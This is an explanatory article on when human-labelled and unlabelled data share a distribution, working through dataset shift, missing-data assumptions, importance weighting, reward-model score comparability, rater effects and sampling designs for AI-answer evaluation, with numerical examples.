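# When human-labelled and unlabelled data share a distribution, and what fails when they do not

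## What the shared-distribution assumption says

Developers of AI systems collect human judgements both to train the systems and to measure how well they work. A judgement may be a yes or no on whether an assistant's answer is acceptable, a grade from one to five, or a tag such as "spam". Machine learning calls each of these a label. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers label a small part of the material and use those labels to draw conclusions about the rest. Survey statisticians, who use a few thousand interviews to describe a whole country, faced the same problem long before and worked out much of the theory.

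The developer has two sets of data. The human-labelled sample has n items, each with features x and a label y that a person gave it. The features are whatever is on record about the item, such as the question, the answer, the topic and the language. The unlabelled pool has N items with features but no labels, and N is usually far larger than n. For example, the developer might have 100,000 answers from an AI assistant, of which people have marked 500 as approved or not approved.

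The developer can use those 500 labels in three ways, each of which relies on them to stand in for human judgements of the other 99,500 answers. The developer can estimate the share of the whole pool that people would approve. The developer can also label every answer by running a judge model, which predicts the human judgement of an item, over all 100,000. Finally, the developer can use the labels to train another model to give the kind of answers people approve.

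### One distribution, with most of its labels hidden

A joint distribution over features and labels can be written as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). The factor p(x) is the mix of inputs, such as the shares of recipe questions and tax questions in the data. The factor p(y|x) is the rule that links an input to its judgement. It is a probability because people disagree. A value of 0.9 means that nine in ten judgements of that input would be approvals. P is the distribution of the pool and Q is that of the human-labelled sample, with p and q for the matching probabilities.

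The shared-distribution assumption is that P and Q are the same joint distribution and that all items are independent draws from it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) starts from this assumption in presenting its method for correcting model-based estimates with a few trusted labels. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes the version for training on both sets at once, in which the labelled pairs come from p(x, y) and the unlabelled inputs come from its marginal, p(x). Both versions take for granted that features and labels mean the same thing in the two sets.

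The assumption covers the pool's labels, although nobody has seen them. Each pool item's label is the judgement it would have received if the same sort of people had been shown it under the same instructions. Most of the problems with the assumption arise because this judgement is hypothetical.

The average label in the sample has expected value E_Q[Y], and the developer wants E_P[Y]. When P = Q, the two are equal, so the sample average is an unbiased estimate for the pool, and the developer needs no model of how people judge. Suppose people would approve 82% of the pool. The average from a random sample of 500 then has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500), or about 0.017, so roughly 95% of such samples give an average within 0.034 of 0.82. The size of the pool has little effect on this error, so 500 labels would do about as well for ten million answers.

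The argument covers any quantity that depends only on an item's features and label, including whether a judge model mislabels the item. If the judge model disagrees with people on 60 of the 500 labelled answers, its error rate is 12% in the sample and about 12% in the pool, or some 12,000 wrong labels, give or take 3,000 for sampling error. The developer learns roughly how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. The judge model must be independent of the labels that test it, a condition that Angelopoulos and colleagues build into their set-up. A judge model that learned from these 500 answers will tend to look more accurate on them than it is. Training rests on the same reasoning, since the algorithm minimises average loss over labelled items and developers hope that this also lowers the average over the pool.

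In research, the assumption often holds because researchers make both sets from a single labelled collection. Oliver and colleagues describe how methods that learn from both sets are usually tested. Researchers take a fully labelled collection such as CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, discard all but 4,000 labels, and treat the remaining images as unlabelled. Angelopoulos and colleagues do the same in most of their demonstrations. For one, they took 1,364,122 labelled images from Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies, drew a small random sample and hid the remaining labels. Good results on such data show what a method can do when the assumption is true, but they are no evidence that it is true of a particular labelling project.

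A project can also make the shared-distribution assumption true by design. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for a fixed pool, labelling a uniformly random subset is enough, wherever the pool came from. But most human labels aren't collected this way, because raters pick their tasks or a team sends them items that looked interesting.

### Three ways in which the two sets can differ

Machine-learning researchers call any difference between the two joint distributions dataset shift. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues describe it as present in most practical applications, with causes that range from the design of an experiment to conditions of use that nobody could reproduce at training time. No single method handles every dataset shift, so researchers study special cases, each of which holds one part of the joint distribution fixed.

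**Covariate shift** means that the mix of inputs differs but the relation between inputs and labels is the same: p(x) ≠ q(x), but p(y|x) = q(y|x). Suppose that 80% of the pool of 100,000 are answers to everyday questions and 20% are answers to hard ones, and that people approve 90% of the everyday answers and 50% of the hard ones. True approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The developer cares about hard questions, so they send the raters 250 answers of each type. The raters approve 225 of the everyday answers and 125 of the hard ones, or 350 out of 500. That average of 0.70 is 12 points too low, even though every label is correct. The sample also overstates the error rate of a judge model that does worse on hard questions. If the model errs on 5% of everyday answers and 40% of hard ones, its error rate is 22.5% in the sample but 12% in the pool.

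**Label shift**, also known as prior probability shift, means that the proportions of the labels differ but the distribution of inputs within each label is the same (p(y) ≠ q(y), but p(x|y) = q(x|y)). Suppose raters receive answers that users flagged with a complaint button. Users press it more often for bad answers than for good ones, but the topic and wording of a bad answer don't affect whether they complain about it. The sample then contains too many bad answers, but they are typical of the bad answers in the pool. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a real example, in which images from an underwater camera show either plankton or other organic matter. The labelled images date from 2013 and the ones to be counted from 2014, and the main change between the years was in how common plankton was.

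Under label shift, a judge model's error rates within each label carry over from the labelled data to the unlabelled pool, though its overall error rate does not. The within-label rates are enough to recover the pool's label proportions. Suppose the judge model passes 90% of the answers that people approve and 20% of those they reject. If it passes 77.4% of the pool, the true approval rate a satisfies 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.774, which gives a = 0.82.

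**Concept shift** means that the same recorded input would receive a different judgement in the two sets, so p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x). For example, the raters may have used last year's guideline, which required only that an answer be correct and polite, while the developer wants to know how the pool would be judged under a new one that also requires a warning on medical advice. Or specialists may have labelled the sample, while the developer wants to know what the general public would approve.

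Covariate shift is easy to mistake for label shift because the approval rate usually differs between the sets in both. In the running example, the rate is 0.70 in the sample and 0.82 in the pool. Label shift would leave the mix of approved answers unchanged, but everyday answers make up 64% of the approved answers in the sample and 88% in the pool, so label shift is ruled out here.

A developer without pool labels cannot make that comparison, but the choice of which distribution to hold fixed changes the estimate. With the same sample and a pool of 60% everyday answers, holding the rule p(y|x) fixed gives a pool approval rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If p(x|y) is fixed instead, everyday answers make up 64.3% of the approved and 16.7% of the rejected answers in the pool, as they do in the sample. The pool can then contain 60% everyday answers only if its approval rate is 0.91, which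 is 17 percentage points higher than the first estimate from the same data. Tasche (2023) explains that unlabelled data cannot distinguish between joint distributions with the same feature distribution, so estimating the pool's labels is an ill-posed problem without a further constraint. That constraint has to come from knowledge of how the sample and the labels were produced.

Sometimes the data can at least refute a constraint. In the original example, 80% of the pool is everyday answers. No approval rate can produce that share from groups with 64.3% and 16.7% everyday answers, so the data rule out pure label shift. Miller and Futoma (2023), in *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data*, turn this kind of check into a score. They estimate each item's chance of lacking a label both directly and through the label-shift assumption, then measure the difference between the two estimates.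 A small difference means that the data are consistent with label shift, but doesn't prove that label shift holds.

### Unlabelled items as missing data

Statisticians reach the same distinctions by treating the pool's labels as missing values. Let R = 1 if an item has a label and R = 0 if not. The distribution of the labelled items is then proportional to p(x, y) multiplied by the chance that an item with features x and judgement y gets a label. Here p describes labelled and unlabelled items together, but with 500 labels among 100,000 items, its difference from the distribution of the unlabelled items alone is negligible. How the labelled items' distribution differs from p depends on how the chance of getting a label varies with x and y.

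| Difference between the sets | What stays the same | What the chance of a label depends on | Missing-data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole joint distribution | Neither features nor judgement | Missing completely at random |
| Covariate shift | The judgement, given the features | Features only | Missing at random |
| Label shift | The features, given the judgement | Judgement only | Not missing at random |
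| Concept shift | Neither, in general | Features and judgement together, or the rule itself has changed | Not missing at random |

The name "missing at random" is misleading because it covers samples that are far from random. In the even split of everyday and hard answers, for example, a hard answer is four times as likely to be labelled as an everyday one, but good and bad hard answers have the same chance of being labelled. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) states that covariate shift and missing at random are equivalent, which follows from the product above. A factor that depends only on x changes the mix of inputs but cancels out of p(y|x). A factor that depends only on y likewise cancels out of p(x|y), which is why Miller and Futoma identify label shift with one kind of data not missing at random.

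The terms come from *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), in which Rubin set out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps. Ignoring it when assessing bias and standard errors requires that the missing data be missing at random and the observed data be "observed at random". Likelihood-based and Bayesian analyses also require the missing data to be missing at random, but instead of the second condition they require only that the parameters of the missing-data process be distinct from the ones under study. In the running example, the plain average of 0.70 is wrong because it ignores how the developer chose the 500 answers. A model of approval for each type of question can safely ignore this, and it gives approval rates of 90% and 50%.

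Later authors have used these terms loosely. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that Rubin's paper does not mention "missing completely at random". They add that his "missing at random" condition concerned only the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later writers mean a condition on every pattern that could have occurred. They cite an exchange of letters in which two statisticians disagreed about whether a data set with no gaps was missing at random, because they used different definitions. Some authors say "missing completely at random" when the gaps depend on the features, which is covariate shift. A developer who reads that a method needs data missing completely at random should therefore check the formula to see which condition is meant.

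Work on learning from labelled and unlabelled data together commonly assumes that labels are missing completely at random. *Semi-supervised linear regression* (2023) objects that this assumption requires full control over which items get labels. A team may have that control if it draws its own labelling sample, but not if it inherits user ratings.

Missing at random is the weaker condition, but it is still demanding. According to *Semi-supervised inference using unlabeled summary statistics* (2024), it essentially requires measuring every factor that influences both the label and the chance of having one. Whether it holds therefore depends on which factors were recorded. If nobody had recorded which questions were hard, the even split would look like concept shift, because seemingly similar answers would be approved at a rate of 0.70 in one set and 0.82 in the other.

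Covariate shift is manageable only if every kind of item in the pool had some chance of getting a label, so that q(x) > 0 wherever p(x) > 0. This condition is called overlap. Suppose that 2% of the pool is in Welsh and no rater reads Welsh. Approval in that slice could be anything from 0 to 1, so the pool average could fall anywhere in a range 0.02 wide, however many English answers the raters label.

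Textbook theory also requires the chance of a label to stay above some fixed positive number as the data grow. Testa, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap*, argue that this is unrealistic when the pool grows much faster than the number of labels. In the running example, an everyday answer has a 1 in 320 chance of a label and a hard one 1 in 80. With the same 500 labels in a pool of ten million, the chances would be 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 8,000. Testa and colleagues show that sound estimates are still possible then, but that they improve more slowly than classical theory predicts, because precision depends on the labels and on how they are spread over the pool.

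### Importance weights and what they cost

Given overlap and a shared rule, there is a simple repair for covariate shift. Each labelled item gets an importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), which is how much more common such items are in the pool than in the sample. The expected value of the weighted label is

E_Q[w(X) Y] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · E[Y|x] = Σ p(x) · E[Y|x] = E_P[Y].

The q(x) cancels, leaving the pool average. The middle step uses the same E[Y|x] for both sets, which is the covariate shift assumption.

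In the running example, everyday answers get the weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and hard ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is (1.6 × 225 + 0.4 × 125)/500 = 410/500 = 0.82. The missing-data view gives the same estimate, because each labelled everyday answer stands for 320 answers in the pool and each hard one for 80, which is the same 4 to 1 ratio as the weights. Weighting also corrects the estimate of the judge model's error rate, from 22.5% to 12%.

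*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) is the standard reference for using such weights in model fitting. It shows that when a model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot express the true rule, the best weight in large samples is the density ratio p(x)/q(x). A model with a single approval rate for all answers is misspecified in this sense. Fitted to the 500 labels, it gives a rate of 0.70 without weights and 0.82 with them. A model with a separate rate for each type of question can express the true rule, so it does not need weights.

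Weighting usually reduces precision, because some labels count for little. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision. Kish's 1965 formula divides the sample size by the mean squared weight, for weights that average one. Here the mean squared weight is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36, so the 500 weighted labels give about as much precision as 500/1.36 ≈ 368 equally weighted ones.

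That figure is a rule of thumb, because the formula doesn't use the labels. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a study of prediction sets calibrated on weighted data, compares three shifts with the same mean squared weight and so the same effective sample size. The variance of the sets' coverage (how often they contain the true value) agreed with Kish's approximation in one case, and was 12% above it and 27% below it in the other two. The running example also departs from the formula. With exactly 250 answers of each type, the weighted average has a standard error of about 0.0164, slightly lower than the 0.0172 of a random sample of 500. It is lower because the heavy weights fall on everyday answers, where people mostly agree, and because fixing the counts removes random variation in the mix. If the pool were 80% hard answers instead, the weighted average would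 be about as precise as one from 372 random labels, which is close to Kish's figure.

When the weights vary a lot, one compromise is to raise them to a power λ between 0 and 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this to Shimodaira as well. According to the survey, full weights are unbiased but unstable in small samples, and flattening them adds stability but introduces bias. In the running example, λ = ½ gives an estimate of 0.77 with an effective sample size of 450.

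Weighting reduces the effective sample size quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose the answers had ten independent yes-or-no features, each split 80/20 in the pool and 50/50 in the sample. The mean squared weight would be 1.36 to the tenth power, or about 21.6, so 500 labels would have an effective sample size of about 23. In the experiments of *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020), weighting could fail in this way even when the true weights were known, and selecting fewer features tended to help. But the missing-at-random condition requires every feature that affects both the judgement and the chance of a label. I know of no general rule for how many features to include, because it depends on which ones actually affect the raters' selection and their verdicts.

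### When the rule itself differs

Everything above assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data share p(y|x). Now suppose the raters used the old guideline, and that under the current one people would approve 80% of the everyday answers in the pool instead of 90%. The approval rate for hard answers stays at 50%. The true approval rate in the pool is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74.

The sample is the same as before, and so are the weights, which depend only on the shares of everyday and hard answers. The weighted estimate is therefore still 0.82, and its 95% interval, about 0.79 to 0.85, does not contain the true value. More labels under the old guideline would narrow the interval around the wrong number. The unweighted average, 0.70, now happens to be closer to the true value, because its two errors partly cancel. Weighting removes only one of those errors.

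The available data do not reveal the problem, because the pool has the same features as before and the labels are consistent with one another. Miller and Futoma note that, for missing data in general, even infinite data would not make an analyst more certain without assumptions, since different values of the missing quantity fit the observations equally well.

In theory, the correct weights are the ratios of the joint distributions, p(x, y)/q(x, y), which equal the ordinary weight multiplied by p(y|x)/q(y|x). For an approved everyday answer the weight is 1.6 × 0.8/0.9, or 1.42, and for a rejected one it is 1.6 × 0.2/0.1, or 3.2. With these weights the sample average is 0.74. But the extra factor contains the pool's own approval rate, which is what the developer set out to learn. Computing it requires judgements made under the pool's rule, or a further assumption about how the rule changed.

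## Making the features and labels comparable

The same answer can get two different judgements if the guideline changes. Other causes are harder to spot, because a column or label can keep its name while its meaning differs between the human-labelled sample and the pool. Developers can check for such differences before computing any weights.

### Domains and tasks

The usual vocabulary comes from transfer learning, the study of how to reuse what a model learned from one set of data on another. *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) defines a domain, {𝒳, P(X)}, as a feature space (the set of possible recorded inputs) and a distribution over it. It defines a task, {𝒴, P(Y|X)}, as a label space (the set of possible judgements) and the rule that links inputs to labels. Two data sets can therefore differ in any of these four components.

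Pan and Yang illustrate all four with document classification, where the features are the terms in each document. Collections in different languages have different feature spaces. Collections on different topics can share a feature space but have different input distributions. The label spaces differ if one collection has two classes and the other has ten. Their example of a changed rule is a change in class balance. This is label shift as defined above, and it generally changes p(y|x) as well.

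Two distributions can be equal only if they cover the same possible items and labels, so the shared-distribution assumption requires identical feature and label spaces. *A Recent Survey of Heterogeneous Transfer Learning* (2023) calls the case where these spaces are identical "homogeneous", but P(x) and P(y|x) may still differ. The even split of everyday and hard answers was an example.

*Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* (2024) treats two feature spaces as equal only if they have the same number of dimensions and those dimensions have the same meaning. Matching column names don't guarantee this. A "length" column might count characters in one set and words in the other, and a "language" column might hold the language of the user's menus in one set and the language of the answer in the other.

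Importance weights require a common feature space because p(x)/q(x) compares the probabilities of the same x. Suppose some answers in the pool contain images, but the labelling tool accepted only text. A developer can put the labelled and unlabelled answers in one larger space by adding a column for images, but q(x) = 0 for every answer with an image, so overlap fails, as it did for the Welsh answers, and the weight is undefined.

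### What raters saw and what the data record

Raters judge what is on their screen, which often differs from what the logging system kept in the data. A rater may see a formatted table where the log has raw markup. The log may keep only the file name of a contract the user attached, and it may leave out earlier turns of the conversation or the search results the assistant used. A rater can check a figure against the search results if they are shown, but otherwise has to go by whether it sounds plausible.

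Let h be something that raters saw but nobody recorded. The rule that the developer can observe is then an average over h:

p(y|x) = Σ p(h|x) · p(y|x, h), summed over the values of h.

If the mix of h differs between the sets, so can p(y|x), even when people judge by exactly the same standards in both.

Suppose h indicates whether an earlier turn set a condition, such as "no nuts", that the answer should respect. Raters read the whole conversation, but the data include only the last question, the answer, and their topic and language. In both the sample and the pool, people approve 95% of everyday answers without such a condition and 70% of those with one. In the pool, 20% of everyday answers have a condition, so the approval rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90, as before. But the developer drew the sample's everyday answers from long conversations, where 60% have a condition, so their approval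 rate is only 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.80.

The recorded columns can match perfectly within the everyday answers, and nothing in them gives the problem away. Weighting by question type yields 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, when the true approval rate is 0.82. This looks like concept shift, but if the developer goes back and records h, it becomes covariate shift:

| Labelled answers | Number | Approved | Share of pool | Weight |
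|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, no earlier condition | 100 | 95 | 64% | 3.2 |
| Everyday, earlier condition | 150 | 105 | 16% | 0.53 |
| Hard | 250 | 125 | 20% | 0.4 |

The weighted average is now 0.82. The extra column reduces the effective sample size from 368 to 226. The developer also needs to know h for the pool, or at least its share there.

Recording h would not help if the raters had never seen the earlier turns. They might then approve 95% of everyday answers whether or not there was a condition, and the weighted estimate would be 0.86. These labels don't vary with h, so weighting by h can't correct them. The developer would need new labels from raters who can see the earlier turns.

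Sometimes the hidden feature is an assumption the rater makes. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compared how programmers and language models choose between two pieces of code. GPT-5 sometimes favoured code with better average-case complexity, roughly its typical running time, where experts may have been considering the worst case. The problem statement did not specify which mattered. No log could have captured the experts' assumption, but the instructions could have specified which case to consider.

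### Labels with different meanings

Two datasets can use the same label but apply different cut-offs. Suppose raters grade answers from one to five, and 40% get a five, 30% a four, 12% a three and the rest a one or two. The approval rate is 82% if "approved" means three or above, but 70% if it means four or above. A developer who has the original grades can apply one cut-off to both datasets, but a developer who has only the "approved" and "rejected" labels may be unable to find out which cut-off the raters used.

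Comparisons raise a similar problem. Raters often see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and some labelling tools also let them declare a tie. *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data, gave annotators three options: A wins, B wins or a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used five, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Suppose raters with a tie option prefer model A's answer in 45% of pairs and model B's in 25%, and call the other 30% ties. A's win rate is 45% if ties count as losses and 64% if the developer discards them. Without a tie option, it would have been 60% if raters had split the close pairs evenly.

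An even split is itself a guess. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers, and this seems most likely to decide the choice when two answers are close in quality. The standard statistical model for comparisons doesn't represent ties (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), so a developer who fits it must decide how to handle them.

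Slight preferences are also less stable than strong ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one "much better", but in only 58.6% where they had called one "slightly better". With so few comparisons, chance could account for the gap. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. Those pairs have cleaner labels, but accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on a pool where many answers are nearly as good as each other.

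The labelled sample and the unlabelled pool may also contain different classes. In a closed label set, both have the same classes. In the partial case, the sample has classes that don't occur in the pool, and in the open case, the pool has classes that are missing from the sample. The open case is common because developers choose the classes before they know what the pool contains. In *They are Not Completely Useless*, Huang, Tai and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier for dogs and cats whose unlabelled images also include wolves and birds. They argue that the wolf images can still help with training because wolves look like dogs. Earlier methods tried to discard or down-weight all images from classes outside the labelled sample.

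A model with two labels must give every item one of them, which is a problem for estimation. Suppose 5% of the 100,000 answers are refusals, the labelled sample contains none, and the guideline doesn't explain how to judge them. A judge model will pass or fail those 5,000 answers based on whatever they resemble. These verdicts can change the reported approval rate by up to five percentage points, and the 500 labels can't be used to check them.

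### Comparisons used to score single answers

The most common use of comparisons is to train a reward model, a judge model whose scores serve as the training signal for another model. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B for prompt x depends on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

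Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Adding the same number c(x) to the scores of all the answers to a prompt x doesn't change the probabilities, because it cancels in the subtraction. The comparisons therefore determine the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, but not how either score compares with the scores of answers to other prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the training loss doesn't establish whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

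*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model scores the preferred answer 101 and the rejected answer 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The model ranks both pairs correctly and gives each preferred answer a 73% chance of beating the rejected one. The usual accuracy test compares answers only within a prompt, so the model's accuracy is 100%. But the rejected answer to the first prompt scores 99 points more than the preferred answer to the second, so when each preferred answer is compared with each rejected one, only three of the four comparisons come out in the right order.

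This matters when a developer wants to label single answers in the pool. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) labels them using one threshold for all prompts, treating answers that score above it as winners and the others as losers. In the example above, any threshold mislabels at least one answer in four.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, a threshold separating all the winners from all the losers exists with high probability. The proof assumes that the scores of winning answers are independent draws from one distribution and those of losing answers from another, that both distributions have thin tails, and that the gap between the two averages is large compared with the spread. For 500 comparisons, equal spreads and a 95% guarantee, their condition requires a gap of about nine times the spread parameter. In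 the example, the averages are 51 and 50, while the scores in each group lie 100 apart. They present the theorem as a conceptual foundation, and in practice choose the threshold that minimises the estimated rate of wrong labels. This method works even when the two groups overlap, but it does not make scores comparable across prompts.

Xu and colleagues address this by pushing the average score of each labelled pair towards zero during training, and they report that this improves learning from unlabelled answers. Full centring would turn both pairs in the example into 0.5 and −0.5, making all four comparisons correct. But centring replaces the missing information with an assumption that the two answers to one prompt are on average as good as the two answers to any other. If both answers to the first prompt were excellent and both answers to the second were dangerous, centring would still score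 the better dangerous answer above the weaker excellent one. Only absolute judgements, such as a yes or no on a few answers of each kind, can show whether that is happening.

### A change of labellers

A label can depend as much on the person giving it as on the item being labelled. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that change people's judgements. Any of these can be h in the formula above, and p(h|x) is then the mix of raters or instructions. Often nobody can check that mix. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that little is known about who labelled most of the data sets used to train reward models.

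Comparing existing data sets is a poor way to measure the effect of the labellers, because the prompts differ too. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes from a public chatbot arena, unlike two other sets of human feedback, did not appear to favour more polite models. It also found that formatting mattered much more in the arena data than in PRISM, a collection about value-laden topics. The paper attributes such differences mainly to subject matter.

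Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by drawing the answers for all their raters from one set. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale.

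The differences carried over to models when Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. An AI model did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, so effects of this size deserve some caution. Raters also disagreed within each group, where agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A rater's group is therefore a rather weak predictor of any single label, though group differences can still shift an average.

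Expertise can change which features of an answer people notice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had 94 American adults and two clinically trained raters assess emotional-support answers written by an AI model. Among other things, the raters looked for endorsement, where an answer agrees with the user's view of what caused a situation or who is to blame. Both experts marked endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of lay raters caught 18 of them (60%). Where both experts saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Lay raters also found answers written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those written in the role of a therapist, although the friend's answers contained more endorsement across the larger set of answers. Developers therefore cannot rely on the public's helpfulness ratings to find endorsement. But the experts agreed only moderately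 with each other on endorsement (a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement), so expert labels aren't a fixed standard either.

The choice of which raters to keep can change the labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two data sets of the kind developers use to train models on human feedback. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so hiring more raters of the same kind would not average it out, as it mostly would with random noise.

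Mixing labels made under different instructions also causes problems in training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that models trained on a combination of pairs judged by opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial cues such as text format. Recording which preference applied to each pair, which in effect makes the instruction a feature, helped avoid such conflicts.

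### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair for mismatched features is to keep only the columns that both sets share. This makes the weights computable, but it can remove the feature that made them valid. If the pool has no record of which questions are hard, dropping that column from the sample leaves the developer with the uncorrected 0.70. Filling in the missing column is better where possible, for example by running the same topic classifier over both sets.

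Mismatched rating scales can be merged into a coarser one if their cut-off points line up. Ali and colleagues measured how much a coarser scale can weaken the effect of training. Fine-tuning reduced the toxicity score by 0.242 with ratings on a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The two-point version also left out the neutral ratings, so having less data may explain part of its smaller reduction.

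An extra label, "none of these", lets raters mark answers that belong to a class nobody foresaw. If 5% of the pool are refusals, about 25 answers in a random sample of 500 would get this label, enough to estimate the share of refusals to within about two percentage points. The developer can then report approval among the remaining answers, or write a rule for refusals. Raters may also use the label to avoid difficult cases, and the approval rate would then cover only the easier part of the pool.

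When raters or instructions change, the most informative repair is to have one batch of answers labelled both ways. In the new-guideline example, raters could judge 100 of the everyday answers again. If 10 approvals become rejections and no rejections become approvals, the everyday approval rate falls from 0.90 to about 0.80, with a standard error of 0.03 on the fall. If a second batch shows no change for hard answers, the pool estimate becomes 0.74, the true value that weighting alone could not reach.

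Such a batch can also be used to convert one group's labelling rate into another's, with the same equation that corrected the judge model under label shift. Suppose lay raters mark endorsement in 18.6% of a pool. With the rates that Chi and colleagues found, experts would mark about (0.186 − 0.14)/(0.60 − 0.14) = 10%. But the 60% is based on only 30 expert-confirmed cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. That uncertainty alone puts the answer between about 8% and 16%. The conversion also assumes that lay raters miss endorsement equally often in the batch and in the pool.

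Some verdicts will change even if the instructions do not. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a repeat test in which people did not prefer the same answer again in about a third of the comparisons. A developer should therefore have part of the batch judged twice under the old guideline, and attribute to the new guideline only the net change beyond the change between those two rounds.

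## Choosing the human sample and checking that it matches

Even when features and labels mean the same thing in both sets, the developer has to decide which answers people should judge. Choosing at random from the pool makes the shared-distribution assumption true by design. Other ways of choosing can be more precise or cheaper, but they rely on a correction, which is not always available.

### Ways of choosing what to label

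In a simple random sample, every answer in the pool is equally likely to be labelled. With 500 labels in a pool of 100,000, that chance is 1 in 200, and the standard error in the running example is 0.0172. The answers that come back labelled must still be a random sample. If the developer sends out 550 random answers and the raters skip the 50 they find hardest, the other 500 no longer represent the pool.

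In a stratified sample, the developer divides the pool into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's approval rate by its share of the pool. Labelling 400 everyday answers and 100 hard ones, in the same proportions as the pool, reduces the standard error to 0.0156 because the mix can no longer vary by chance. The most precise split gives each group labels in proportion to its share of the pool multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. With standard deviations of 0.3 for everyday answers and 0.5 for hard ones, that means 353 everyday answers and 147 hard ones, for a standard error of 0.0152. This split is only slightly more precise, but stratifying also guarantees enough hard answers to report on them separately.

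Targeted sampling gives each answer its own probability of being labelled. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) propose labelling more of the items a model is uncertain about and relying on its predictions where it is confident. Their confidence intervals are valid for any prediction model. They report that, on data from opinion research, census analysis and proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins), the method needed far fewer labels than methods that choose items without using the model.

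To see how this works, let f(x) be the judge model's prediction, πᵢ the chance of a label that the developer gave answer i, and Rᵢ = 1 if that answer got a label and 0 if not. The estimate of the pool average is

(1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))], summed over the pool.

On average Rᵢ equals πᵢ, so the two cancel and leave the average of yᵢ, however poor the predictions are. Dividing by the chance of selection is called inverse-probability weighting. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) points out that the version with predictions closely resembles augmented inverse-probability weighting. The developer has to record every πᵢ when choosing the answers, and none of them may be zero.

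The variance of the estimate is roughly Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/πᵢ, divided by N². For a fixed number of labels, it is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to the root-mean-square error of the predictions for that kind of answer. The judge model in the running example is wrong on 5% of everyday answers and 40% of hard ones. Its root-mean-square errors are the square roots of these rates, 0.22 and 0.63, so a hard answer should be about 2.8 times as likely to get a label as an everyday one.

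| Design, with 500 labels | Everyday | Hard | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random, no judge model | about 400 | about 100 | 0.0172 |
| Stratified, best split, no judge model | 353 | 147 | 0.0152 |
| Equal chances, with judge model | about 400 | about 100 | 0.0155 |
| Best targeting, with judge model | 293 | 207 | 0.0137 |
| Excessive targeting, with judge model | 50 | 450 | 0.0260 |
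| Half random, half excessive targeting | 225 | 275 | 0.0142 |

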